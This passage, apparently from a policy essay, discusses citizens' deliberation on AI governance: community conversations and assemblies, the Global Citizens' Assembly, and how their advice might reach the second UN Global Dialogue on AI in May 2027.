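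The campaign wants hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next Dialogue, but at the end of July the next steps had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026). In September the organisers held workshops to design a toolkit for local groups. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) distinguishes three formats. A community conversation lasts 90 minutes to three hours and is open to anyone. Community assemblies are longer and more structured, and citizens' assemblies are much more formal. The conversations are cheap and can reach people whom a lottery would miss, but they attract people who already care about AI, so their conclusions would not represent world opinion.

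The Global Citizens' Assembly, a more formal body backed by Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, has yet to deliberate on AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, expected it to start doing so in early 2026. It first convened 100 people, chosen by lot, to deliberate on climate, and in May 2026 Davies was still recommending its method for AI. A separate coalition that includes UN agencies plans deliberative polls on AI in more than 100 countries. Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, in a paper published by DemocracyNext, argue for local and regional engagement instead of starting at the global level. Their approach suits schools and public services better than it suits a race between great powers.

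The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will go to a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. Organisers have only five months before the May meeting to raise money and recruit members around the world, so short conversations are much more likely than a global assembly. The advice would go to the Dialogue, which cannot make rules, and then to the September review, where governments may ignore it. In East Belgium, citizens know which committee must answer them. The co-chairs could take on that role by publishing, with the common understandings, a list of what the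 assemblies asked for and how governments replied.
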